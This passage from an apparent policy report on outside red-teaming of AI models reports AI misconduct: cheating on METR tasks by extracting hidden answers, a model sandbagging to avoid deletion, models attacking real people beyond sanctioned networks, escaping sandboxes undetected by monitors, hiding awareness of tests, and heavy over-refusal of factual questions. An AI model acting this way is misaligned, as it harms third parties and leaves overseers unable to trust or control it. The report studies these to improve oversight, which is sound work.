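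In the other half, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. They also refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, which avoided many false answers but made the models less useful.

Neither company treated the scores as a ranking of the models, and limits in the testing justified that caution. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that its red-teamers had written to defeat OpenAI's models, which gave Claude an advantage. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared weaker than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Anthropic could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its testing tools did not work well with that model.

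A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to report them. That makes Anthropic's favourable account of o3 more convincing than the same account from OpenAI would have been. A competitor also asks different questions. OpenAI wrote that most of the weaknesses Anthropic found matched problems it was already working on, but that some of Anthropic's scenarios, including those about whistleblowing, were less conventional. However, all the models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release.

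### Contests and bug bounties

An open contest brings in far more people than a company could hire. The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. AISI sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people took part and made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden purchase.

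The contest had 44 simulated settings and 22 models, some unreleased, with their names hidden from participants. The agents had only simulated tools, so a successful attack did no real damage. Automated judges assessed the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts. The organisers awarded prizes from a $171,800 fund for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being first to break a model.

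More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. The success rate was 12.7% per user session, which could include several attempts. Attacks placed in material that an agent read while working succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that the user typed directly. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour, and the more capable models were not reliably more robust. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

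The prizes encouraged people to repeat whatever worked, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use. The contest's lasting product was its collection of attacks. Gray Swan has continued to collect attacks, and it used 1,810 from its 2026 contests to test Astra. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

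A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report faults. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the 2023 promise to reward such reports into two requirements: a company should run bounties, contests or prizes, and any bounty it already has should cover its AI systems. The second requirement matters because software companies had paid for reports of ordinary security bugs for years.

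Early bounty programmes often excluded faults specific to AI. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that such a bounty arguably complied with it.

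Setting bounties for jailbreaks is harder than for ordinary bugs, because a slight rewording may count as a new jailbreak. Anthropic therefore paid only for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got a model to answer all ten of its forbidden questions. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to find one, and none won the full $15,000 prize. Anthropic then opened an updated system to anyone for a week in February 2025, and one participant found a universal jailbreak.

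### The dispute over independence

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good case for judging how independent an invited tester can be, because METR published the terms. OpenAI gave METR the final model, its raw reasoning, and a version without safeguards. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company.

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested, which made the measurement difficult. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates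 robust.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on other test scores provided by OpenAI. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour. A later model that showed less bad behaviour might only have learned to hide it, and METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test, without deep access to internal systems, could not determine whether it had.

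METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR and OpenAI informally agreed that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. There is no sign of censorship in this case, and the approval rule might matter only if a tester found something the developer badly wanted to keep quiet.

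Critics also object that developers choose their testers and decide how much time they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that access remains at the developer's discretion, and that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* found that evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks, and often cannot verify the information they receive about the model.

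OpenAI argues that outside testing firms it has used for several launches know its policies and safeguards better and can improve their attacks over time. But a firm that wants to be invited back may hesitate to embarrass its client. The four unnamed firms that tested Astra could see which part of the safeguards had blocked an attack, an advantage over ordinary users, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and OpenAI then added defences against them. The extra access, the scale of the search or the criteria may explain the difference, so it is not evidence that the firms held back.

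### Researchers without an invitation

Researchers who test a model uninvited can choose their own questions and publish when they like, but they take a legal risk. A company's terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and jailbreak research consists of such attempts. The company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of lawsuits and account suspensions discourages good-faith research. They considered invitation programmes an inadequate substitute for independent research because these reach few people and are not independent of the company. They asked developers to promise a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for disclosing faults, and a technical safe harbour, under which it would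 not suspend their accounts for the research.

An attacker can claim to be a researcher. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, or offer an independent appeal after a suspension. With either option, the company would give up some control over who uses its model, but it could still act against anyone who caused harm.

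A copyright exemption would probably not have solved the problem. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the law on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Unless lawmakers pass a separate protection, most of the responsibility for protecting researchers falls on the companies.

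Safe harbours also do little good if researchers have nowhere to send their findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting faults, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected. Many of the attacks in the 2025 contest worked on more than one company's models, which supports the proposal for a shared system. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have examined how far the disclosure methods used in computer security could work for AI safeguards.

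### Security, cost and the remedies tried

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Staff must spend time preparing and supporting a custom version of a model, and each copy of the weights on someone else's computers is another that could be stolen. Testers may also learn trade secrets, or details of safeguards that would help attackers. METR itself considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive technical information.

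Two incidents in July 2026 strengthened the security argument. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off, to see what an attacker could do with them. In one such test, the models went beyond the simulated networks they had permission to attack and acted against real people and organisations. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

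OpenAI (2026) reported that AISI had told the models which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days into the test and contained the activity within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later. The other incident happened at Irregular, where a misconfiguration connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. An OpenAI model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, much as Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company.

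These cases justify stricter conditions for outside tests, but they are a weak argument for keeping the tests in-house, since the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI promised to review how it and its partners agree on scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping rules, and to set up clearer ways of reporting incidents. It did not conclude that the tests should be kept in-house. In October, AISI described changes to its own security.

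Developers can tighten security without reducing testers' access. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let testers work through a controlled connection, as OpenAI did with the four red-teaming firms. It can also share internal records under a confidentiality agreement and still let the tester publish its conclusions, as METR's arrangement nearly did.

In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage. It asked METR to review the argument and published the review alongside the report, with some text redacted. This let an outsider challenge the argument for safety as well as the test scores. However, this was a trial run. Opus 4 was already in public use, and Anthropic's safety policy did not depend on the report.

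No arrangement described here lets an external tester delay a release. In 2024 METR's Chris Painter told Transformer that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

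## What a red-team result can and cannot show

If a red team breaks a model's safeguards even once, it has proved that a weakness exists, provided the grader was right to judge the answer harmful. If it finds no weakness, that shows only that those testers did not find one with the methods and time they had. The difference matters when a company cites a failure to find weaknesses as a reason to release a model.

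### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 requests and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would give this result less than 5% of the time. For n attempts, the cutoff is found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

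If 3,000 attempts produce no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. To bring the limit down to one in a million, they would need about three million attempts without a failure.

Small tests easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research saw GPT-6 Astra falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated task (0.17%), but its figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol came from only 100 runs. At Astra's rate, about 84% of 100-run tests would find no falsification.

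The rule also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 30 ideas, and a model that resists one wording usually resists the others, the effective number of attempts is closer to 30 and the limit rises to about 10%. The grader may also miss failures, so a run with no recorded failures may still contain some. When AISI measured how often models cheat in its tests, it treated the results as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

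The bigger problem is that attackers do not pick requests at random. Suppose a phrase always defeats a model's safeguards but occurs in only one of every ten million ordinary requests. A random test of 3,000 requests would have a 0.03% chance of including it, and the testers' estimate for ordinary use would be sound. But if somebody finds the phrase and posts it online, the failure rate is 100% for everyone who copies it, and the 0.1% limit does not apply to them.

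Red-teamers search for such phrases as an attacker would, so they are more likely to find them than a random test is. But their search does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter failures, and if it finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on the searcher's skill. Mozilla's search for bugs in its Firefox browser is an example from ordinary software. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said, in a comment quoted by Help Net Security, that each round of work with a new Claude model left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Claude Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

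### When testers get less than the model can do

Tests of dangerous ability are lopsided in the same way. Success shows that a model can do a dangerous task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or another tool. For example, Astra did not break any fully hardened target in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's own specialists got it to break into a hardened browser. It is safer to treat a low score as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

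A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the right answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. More time and better tools would not have corrected that score.

### Biology questions and laboratory work

Testers often have to measure a stand-in for the harm they care about, because they can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. For biological risk, the usual stand-in is a set of questions about laboratory methods, and by 2025 leading models were outscoring experts on some of these sets. Inferring danger from such a score requires assuming that a model that can answer the questions can also make a beginner competent in a laboratory.

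*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, but nobody received protocols or technical instruction. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

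Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

A finding of "no significant difference" needs the same caution as other clean results. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large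 one unlikely, at least for beginners using those models.

The trial also suggests why question-and-answer tests can overstate the danger from beginners. An expert who writes a test question knows what to ask and which terms to use, but a beginner may not. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

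Still, the result is a poor guide to the risk in late 2026. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only partway through, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder. Anthropic's biology exercise used the far newer Mythos 5.2, but the participants were teams of experts, and graders scored their written reports. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model still cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes. Neither exercise shows what a beginner could do in a laboratory with a current model.

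A proxy test can hide a danger as well as exaggerate one. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that it was impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The score alone would have shown only that the model failed the test.

### Models that suspect a test

A test of how a model behaves is useful only if the model behaves similarly when nobody is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

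A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. The 96% also comes from a single test, and other measures give quite different numbers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a choice. Anthropic found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Testers also can't rely on models to mention their suspicions. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

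Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 look more reassuring. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the model was not supposed to leave. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also said that the model's output expressed suspicion of a test more often than that of other recent Claude models, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

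The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that training improved the model, or that the model recognised the trap. Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt that recognising the trap explains the whole fall. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score in the audits, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. This is weak evidence, though, because the audits and the sandbox were different tests.

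In a different kind of sandbox test, AISI asked models to escape while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest simulated sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

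These results are compatible, because Anthropic measured how often the model breaks out without being asked and AISI measured how well it can do so on request. Mythos 5.2 seems less likely to try to escape than its predecessors, but harder to catch if it does try. Redwood Research, a safety research group, argues that testers could use measures of a model's ability to evade detection to decide how far to trust a clean alignment assessment. On that reasoning, AISI's result makes Anthropic's sandbox figures weaker evidence for its "low" rating of catastrophic alignment risk, although the company also relied on outside tests, internal transcripts and monitoring during training. Anthropic had already raised that rating from "very low" before it released Mythos 5.2, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

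Knowing how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test would help in interpreting red-team results. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Apollo Research, 2025) describes experiments in which models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed their awareness of a test, and fewer when they added it. Such models look better in tests than they would elsewhere. But a model can also behave worse because it believes that nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the AISI test that reached the open internet in July.

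In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that can convince itself that a real person is imaginary is dangerous whether or not it is sincere. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

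Cheema criticizes Anthropic for reporting how common test awareness was in the Mythos 5.2 system card but giving little or no estimate of its effect. The effect is more useful to know, because an awareness rate of 96% is harmless if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, while even 10% could distort the results if it behaves much worse when it doesn't suspect one.

Testers can try to make their tests harder for models to recognise. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* introduces alignment tests in which Claude models, when asked, could not reliably tell simulated coding sessions from real ones. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activity, so that they can detect when a model is aware of a test but does not write this down, and can steer the model to see what changes. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos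 Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it said that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed the models' behaviour.

### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that some uses of AI red-teaming come close to it. Their case has four premises:

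1. The term has no settled meaning. Of the 104 papers they classified, 20 relied on people working by hand, 42 added AI to that work, 14 used algorithms to search for attacks, and 28 attacked a particular part of a system. All of these went by the same name.
2. Each exercise covers only some risks, and the choice of testers affects which ones. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes for a task kept to subjects where attacks were easy and could leave harder ones untested.
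3. Outsiders learn too little to judge the work. Developers published examples of harmful output from only three of the six exercises in the study, and complete costs from none.
4. A bad result need not change anything. All six exercises found problems, none stopped a release, and the accounts of repairs were often vague.

They conclude from these premises that anyone who presents red-teaming as an answer to every risk is mostly offering reassurance. This claim is narrower than the phrase "security theatre" suggests, and they accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

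The premises about meaning and coverage still hold. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise criticizes red-teaming for concentrating on technical flaws in models and argues that it is only a small part of the tools needed for safety. Reporting has improved, since system cards now include many failure rates and some outsiders' findings. The claim that no exercise stopped a release was true of those six cases, but OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal tests can stop one.

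Vague terms and reports with little detail prevent outsiders from knowing whether red-teaming works, but it could still work. Feffer and colleagues themselves found that in all six of their cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge scepticism about red-teaming and respond with lessons from red-teaming more than 100 Microsoft products, where the aim was to imitate real attacks on whole systems.

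Defenders of red-teaming also have to show that developers fix the problems testers find. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found that most of the weaknesses researchers had reported to developers persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers made it reveal training data, but only once they had published their findings, 90 days after first telling the company.

### Whether the repairs reduce harm

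More recent figures are better for defenders. Gray Swan's collected attacks were much less likely to succeed against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol, and successive Claude models left Anthropic's sandbox far less often. But the models compared differ in much more than the faults their developers repaired. A later model can also lose some of the gains, as GPT-6.2 Astra's weaker resistance to jailbreaks shows.

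A fairer test would compare the same model before and after repairs. One team would attack the model, and the developer would repair the flaws it found. A new team that had not seen the first attacks would then try both versions. If the repaired version resisted the new attacks better, the developer would have done more than block a list of known prompts.

No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether more red-teaming before release leads to less harm afterwards. Such a study would be difficult because the leading developers red-team all their main models, leaving no untested group for comparison, and much misuse goes undetected. A developer could partly test the effect by releasing a fix to some users before others and comparing confirmed misuse in the two groups, but only the developer has the records needed to do this.

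The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release remains necessary but should no longer be the centre of efforts to control AI. It proposes shifting the emphasis to staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Monitoring and incident records would also supply some of the missing evidence about red-teaming, if developers let outsiders see them.

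## Sharing threat information between companies and with governments

Because many jailbreaks work on more than one company's model, a warning from one developer can let a competitor fix a fault before criminals find it. But the company that sends the warning takes on a burden for a rival's benefit.

### The incentive to stay silent

Suppose two firms each discover a weakness that also affects the other. Sending a warning lowers the sender's payoff by 2, because of staff time, legal review and the embarrassment of admitting a fault, and raises the receiver's payoff by 10. The table gives firm A's payoff first, then firm B's.

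| | B sends a warning | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends a warning** | 8, 8 | −2, 10 |
| **A stays silent** | 10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both firms share warnings, each saves 10 and loses 2, for a net gain of 8. If neither shares, each gets 0. But A does better by staying silent whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if B sends a warning, and 0 instead of −2 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so in a single round both stay silent, although both would prefer the result of sharing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

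The calculation changes if firms deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each firm shares until the other withholds a warning, then never shares again. Let r be the probability, after each round, that another round will follow. A firm that keeps sharing can expect 8 + 8r + 8r² + …, which adds up to 8/(1 − r). A firm that withholds gets 10 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as withholding if 8/(1 − r) is at least 10, which requires r to be at least 0.2.

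However, this assumes that each firm immediately notices when the other withholds something, but a competitor that sends no warnings may have found nothing. If a firm notices withholding with probability q in each round, sharing is the better choice when r, the chance of another round, is at least 1/(1 + 4q). With q at 10%, the required chance rises to about 71%. If withholding always goes unnoticed, repetition doesn't help.

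A common forum can improve these odds. It makes future dealings more likely, and legal terms agreed in advance make each warning easier to send. It also gives each member more to lose. In a forum of six firms where everyone shares, each member gains 50 from the five warnings it receives and loses 2 by sending its own, assuming that this loss doesn't rise with the number of recipients. Withholding its warning would save a member only 2 per round, while expulsion would deprive it of the net gain of 48. The forum's staff may also see which members take warnings and never send any.

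The true costs are unknown and could be higher or lower than 2. A company that expects to win customers when a rival's model fails in public has an extra reason to withhold a warning. But a disaster caused by one company's model could bring stricter rules for all of them. If preventing a rival's disaster is worth more than 2 to the sender, the sender benefits from giving a warning even in a single round.

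### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The forum had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. During that time, it also tested the idea on material that members were publishing anyway. It notified researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

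The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission. A member might share the identity of a likely attacker or the route an attack took.
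- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

A single case could involve all three. If a criminal group stole an employee's password to reach an unreleased model, the theft would be a threat. The prompt the group used to get past the model's refusals would be a vulnerability, and the model's ability to write working attacks on power stations would be a capability of concern.

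The FMF wants the agreement to cover major risks to national security and public safety, especially weapons and advanced hacking, so ordinary fraud or political propaganda made with a chatbot probably falls outside it. At first only the six member firms could take part, which left out ten of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments.

Competition law complicates this kind of agreement because it restricts what rivals may tell each other about their business. A jailbreak prompt reveals little about a company's plans, but if a company shares news that an unreleased model has a dangerous new ability, a competitor could infer what it will launch and roughly when. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* describes legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it doesn't explain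 how they work.

Some of the legal uncertainty evidently remains after the agreement. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when information that a company voluntarily gives a government agency might become public (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A company that fears a public records request has good reason to withhold its early findings.

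According to the February update, members had shared information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Such prompts are difficult for every developer to handle, and shared test data could spare each of them from building its own. The FMF planned to try sharing with companies outside the forum, beginning with other leading AI developers.

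The FMF did not publish how many warnings members had sent, how quickly they sent them or whether any member had fixed a fault as a result. It reported that sharing had "supported" the firms' efforts to improve safety, which could be true whether they had shared one useful jailbreak or a thousand. Some secrecy is necessary, but aggregate figures would reveal little. The forum could publish, for example, the number of warnings in a year, the median delay before members received them, and the share of recipients that found the same weakness in their own models. Without such figures, the update shows that members have used the channel, but not that it has made their models safer.

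Such channels have existed for much longer in cybersecurity. Companies in industries such as banking exchange warnings about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Meserole wants policymakers to build on these centres and on companies' existing links with government, because trusted relationships take time to develop. He also recommends prioritising the usefulness of warnings over their number.

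Research on other cybersecurity sharing schemes supports that advice. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) examined a volunteer coalition of more than 4,000 members that formed to fight online crime related to COVID-19. The coalition mostly collected information already available from industry sources. Existing detection systems already covered 58.4% of the web domains on its blocklist, but only 25.1% of those that concerned COVID-19, so the coalition added the most where the threat was new. This is modestly encouraging for the FMF, whose members deal with many new threats, although the study did not measure whether the blocklist prevented any crime.

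Schemes can also decline without their members announcing it. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators shared through a federal programme had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Outsiders could learn of that fall because someone had counted the indicators, but the public would have no way to tell if sharing through the FMF fell by as much.

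A jailbreak is harder to act on than a typical cybersecurity indicator, such as a web address or the signature of a malicious file, which a recipient can block automatically within minutes. The recipient of a jailbreak has to check whether it works on its own model, then retrain the model or adjust a filter without blocking legitimate requests. The number of warnings would therefore be a poor measure of the FMF's success unless the FMF also reported what recipients did with them.

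### Sharing information about copied models

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that companies were using the forum to counter rivals that copy models through their outputs. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends many requests to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. Companies often do this legitimately, for instance to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. The industry calls it adversarial distillation when someone does it on a large scale in breach of the provider's terms.

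Someone trying to copy AI models can spread requests across many accounts and several providers, so that each provider sees only a small part of the activity. If the providers share information, they may recognise a pattern that none of them could see alone.

People can dispute whether this serves safety or only the companies' profits. Meserole argues that it serves safety because distillation transfers a teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals can use distillation to speed up their AI development, and government-linked hackers can then use the resulting models. If a rival releases the copied model openly, criminals can run it without any provider monitoring or blocking them.

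The commercial motive is equally clear. A company spends heavily on developing a model, and a copier can sell something similar for less. Looking at what was copied helps separate the two motives. If a rival copies a model's skill at writing advertisements, the developer loses business but nobody is in danger. If the rival copies its hacking ability and publishes the weights, anyone can use that ability and nobody can recall it. Only information about the second case belongs in a safety forum.

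Meserole's point about safeguards is partly an argument about open release. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, even if its developer didn't distill it from another model. Distillation adds to the danger only if it makes such models capable sooner. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months. This shows that these abilities spread quickly, but not how much distillation contributes to that speed. Meserole also told Congress that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective without action on distillation. That seems too strong, since a water company that repairs its software is safer whatever happens to AI models.

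The safety concern is real, but it accounts for only part of what the companies gain. Sharing information about a copier also has fewer drawbacks for them than most other sharing, because they have a common competitor and nothing embarrassing to admit. The cost of 2 in the earlier example may therefore disappear. Cooperation against copying is thus weak evidence that the same companies would promptly tell each other about serious faults in their own models.

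Sharing information about distillation also raises the antitrust problem again. If companies exchange technical signs of copying and each decides for itself which accounts to close, they are doing roughly what security teams do in other industries. Agreeing together to cut off a competitor would be much riskier legally. Meserole testified that clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

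### Published threat reports

Much of what the public knows about how people misuse AI comes from AI companies' own published reports. These reports can help those excluded from closed forums, such as employers, newspapers and smaller AI developers.

Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the victims. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, the model helped choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. The report also covered North Koreans who used Claude to fraudulently get remote jobs at American technology companies, and a criminal with little technical skill who built and sold ransomware. Employers who read about the job fraud can check applicants' identities more carefully, even if they have never used an AI product.

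In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described the findings in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention.

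These details are useful because they show where the campaigns succeeded. The automated comments achieved little, but editors published the fake journalists' articles. Editors can respond by checking that an unfamiliar contributor exists, without having to determine whether AI wrote the article.

However, threat reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is. A company can describe only the operations it has caught, and it decides which of those to publish. A rise in the number of cases could mean more misuse or better detection. OpenAI also sees mainly what happens on its own service, and a banned operator can move to a competitor's model or an open-weight one. A private warning could help the competitor recognise the operator, whereas the operator can also read a public report and learn how the campaign was detected. Companies can use both channels, as when the FMF passed on the findings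 of OpenAI's earlier reports to other firms.

### When the information is itself dangerous

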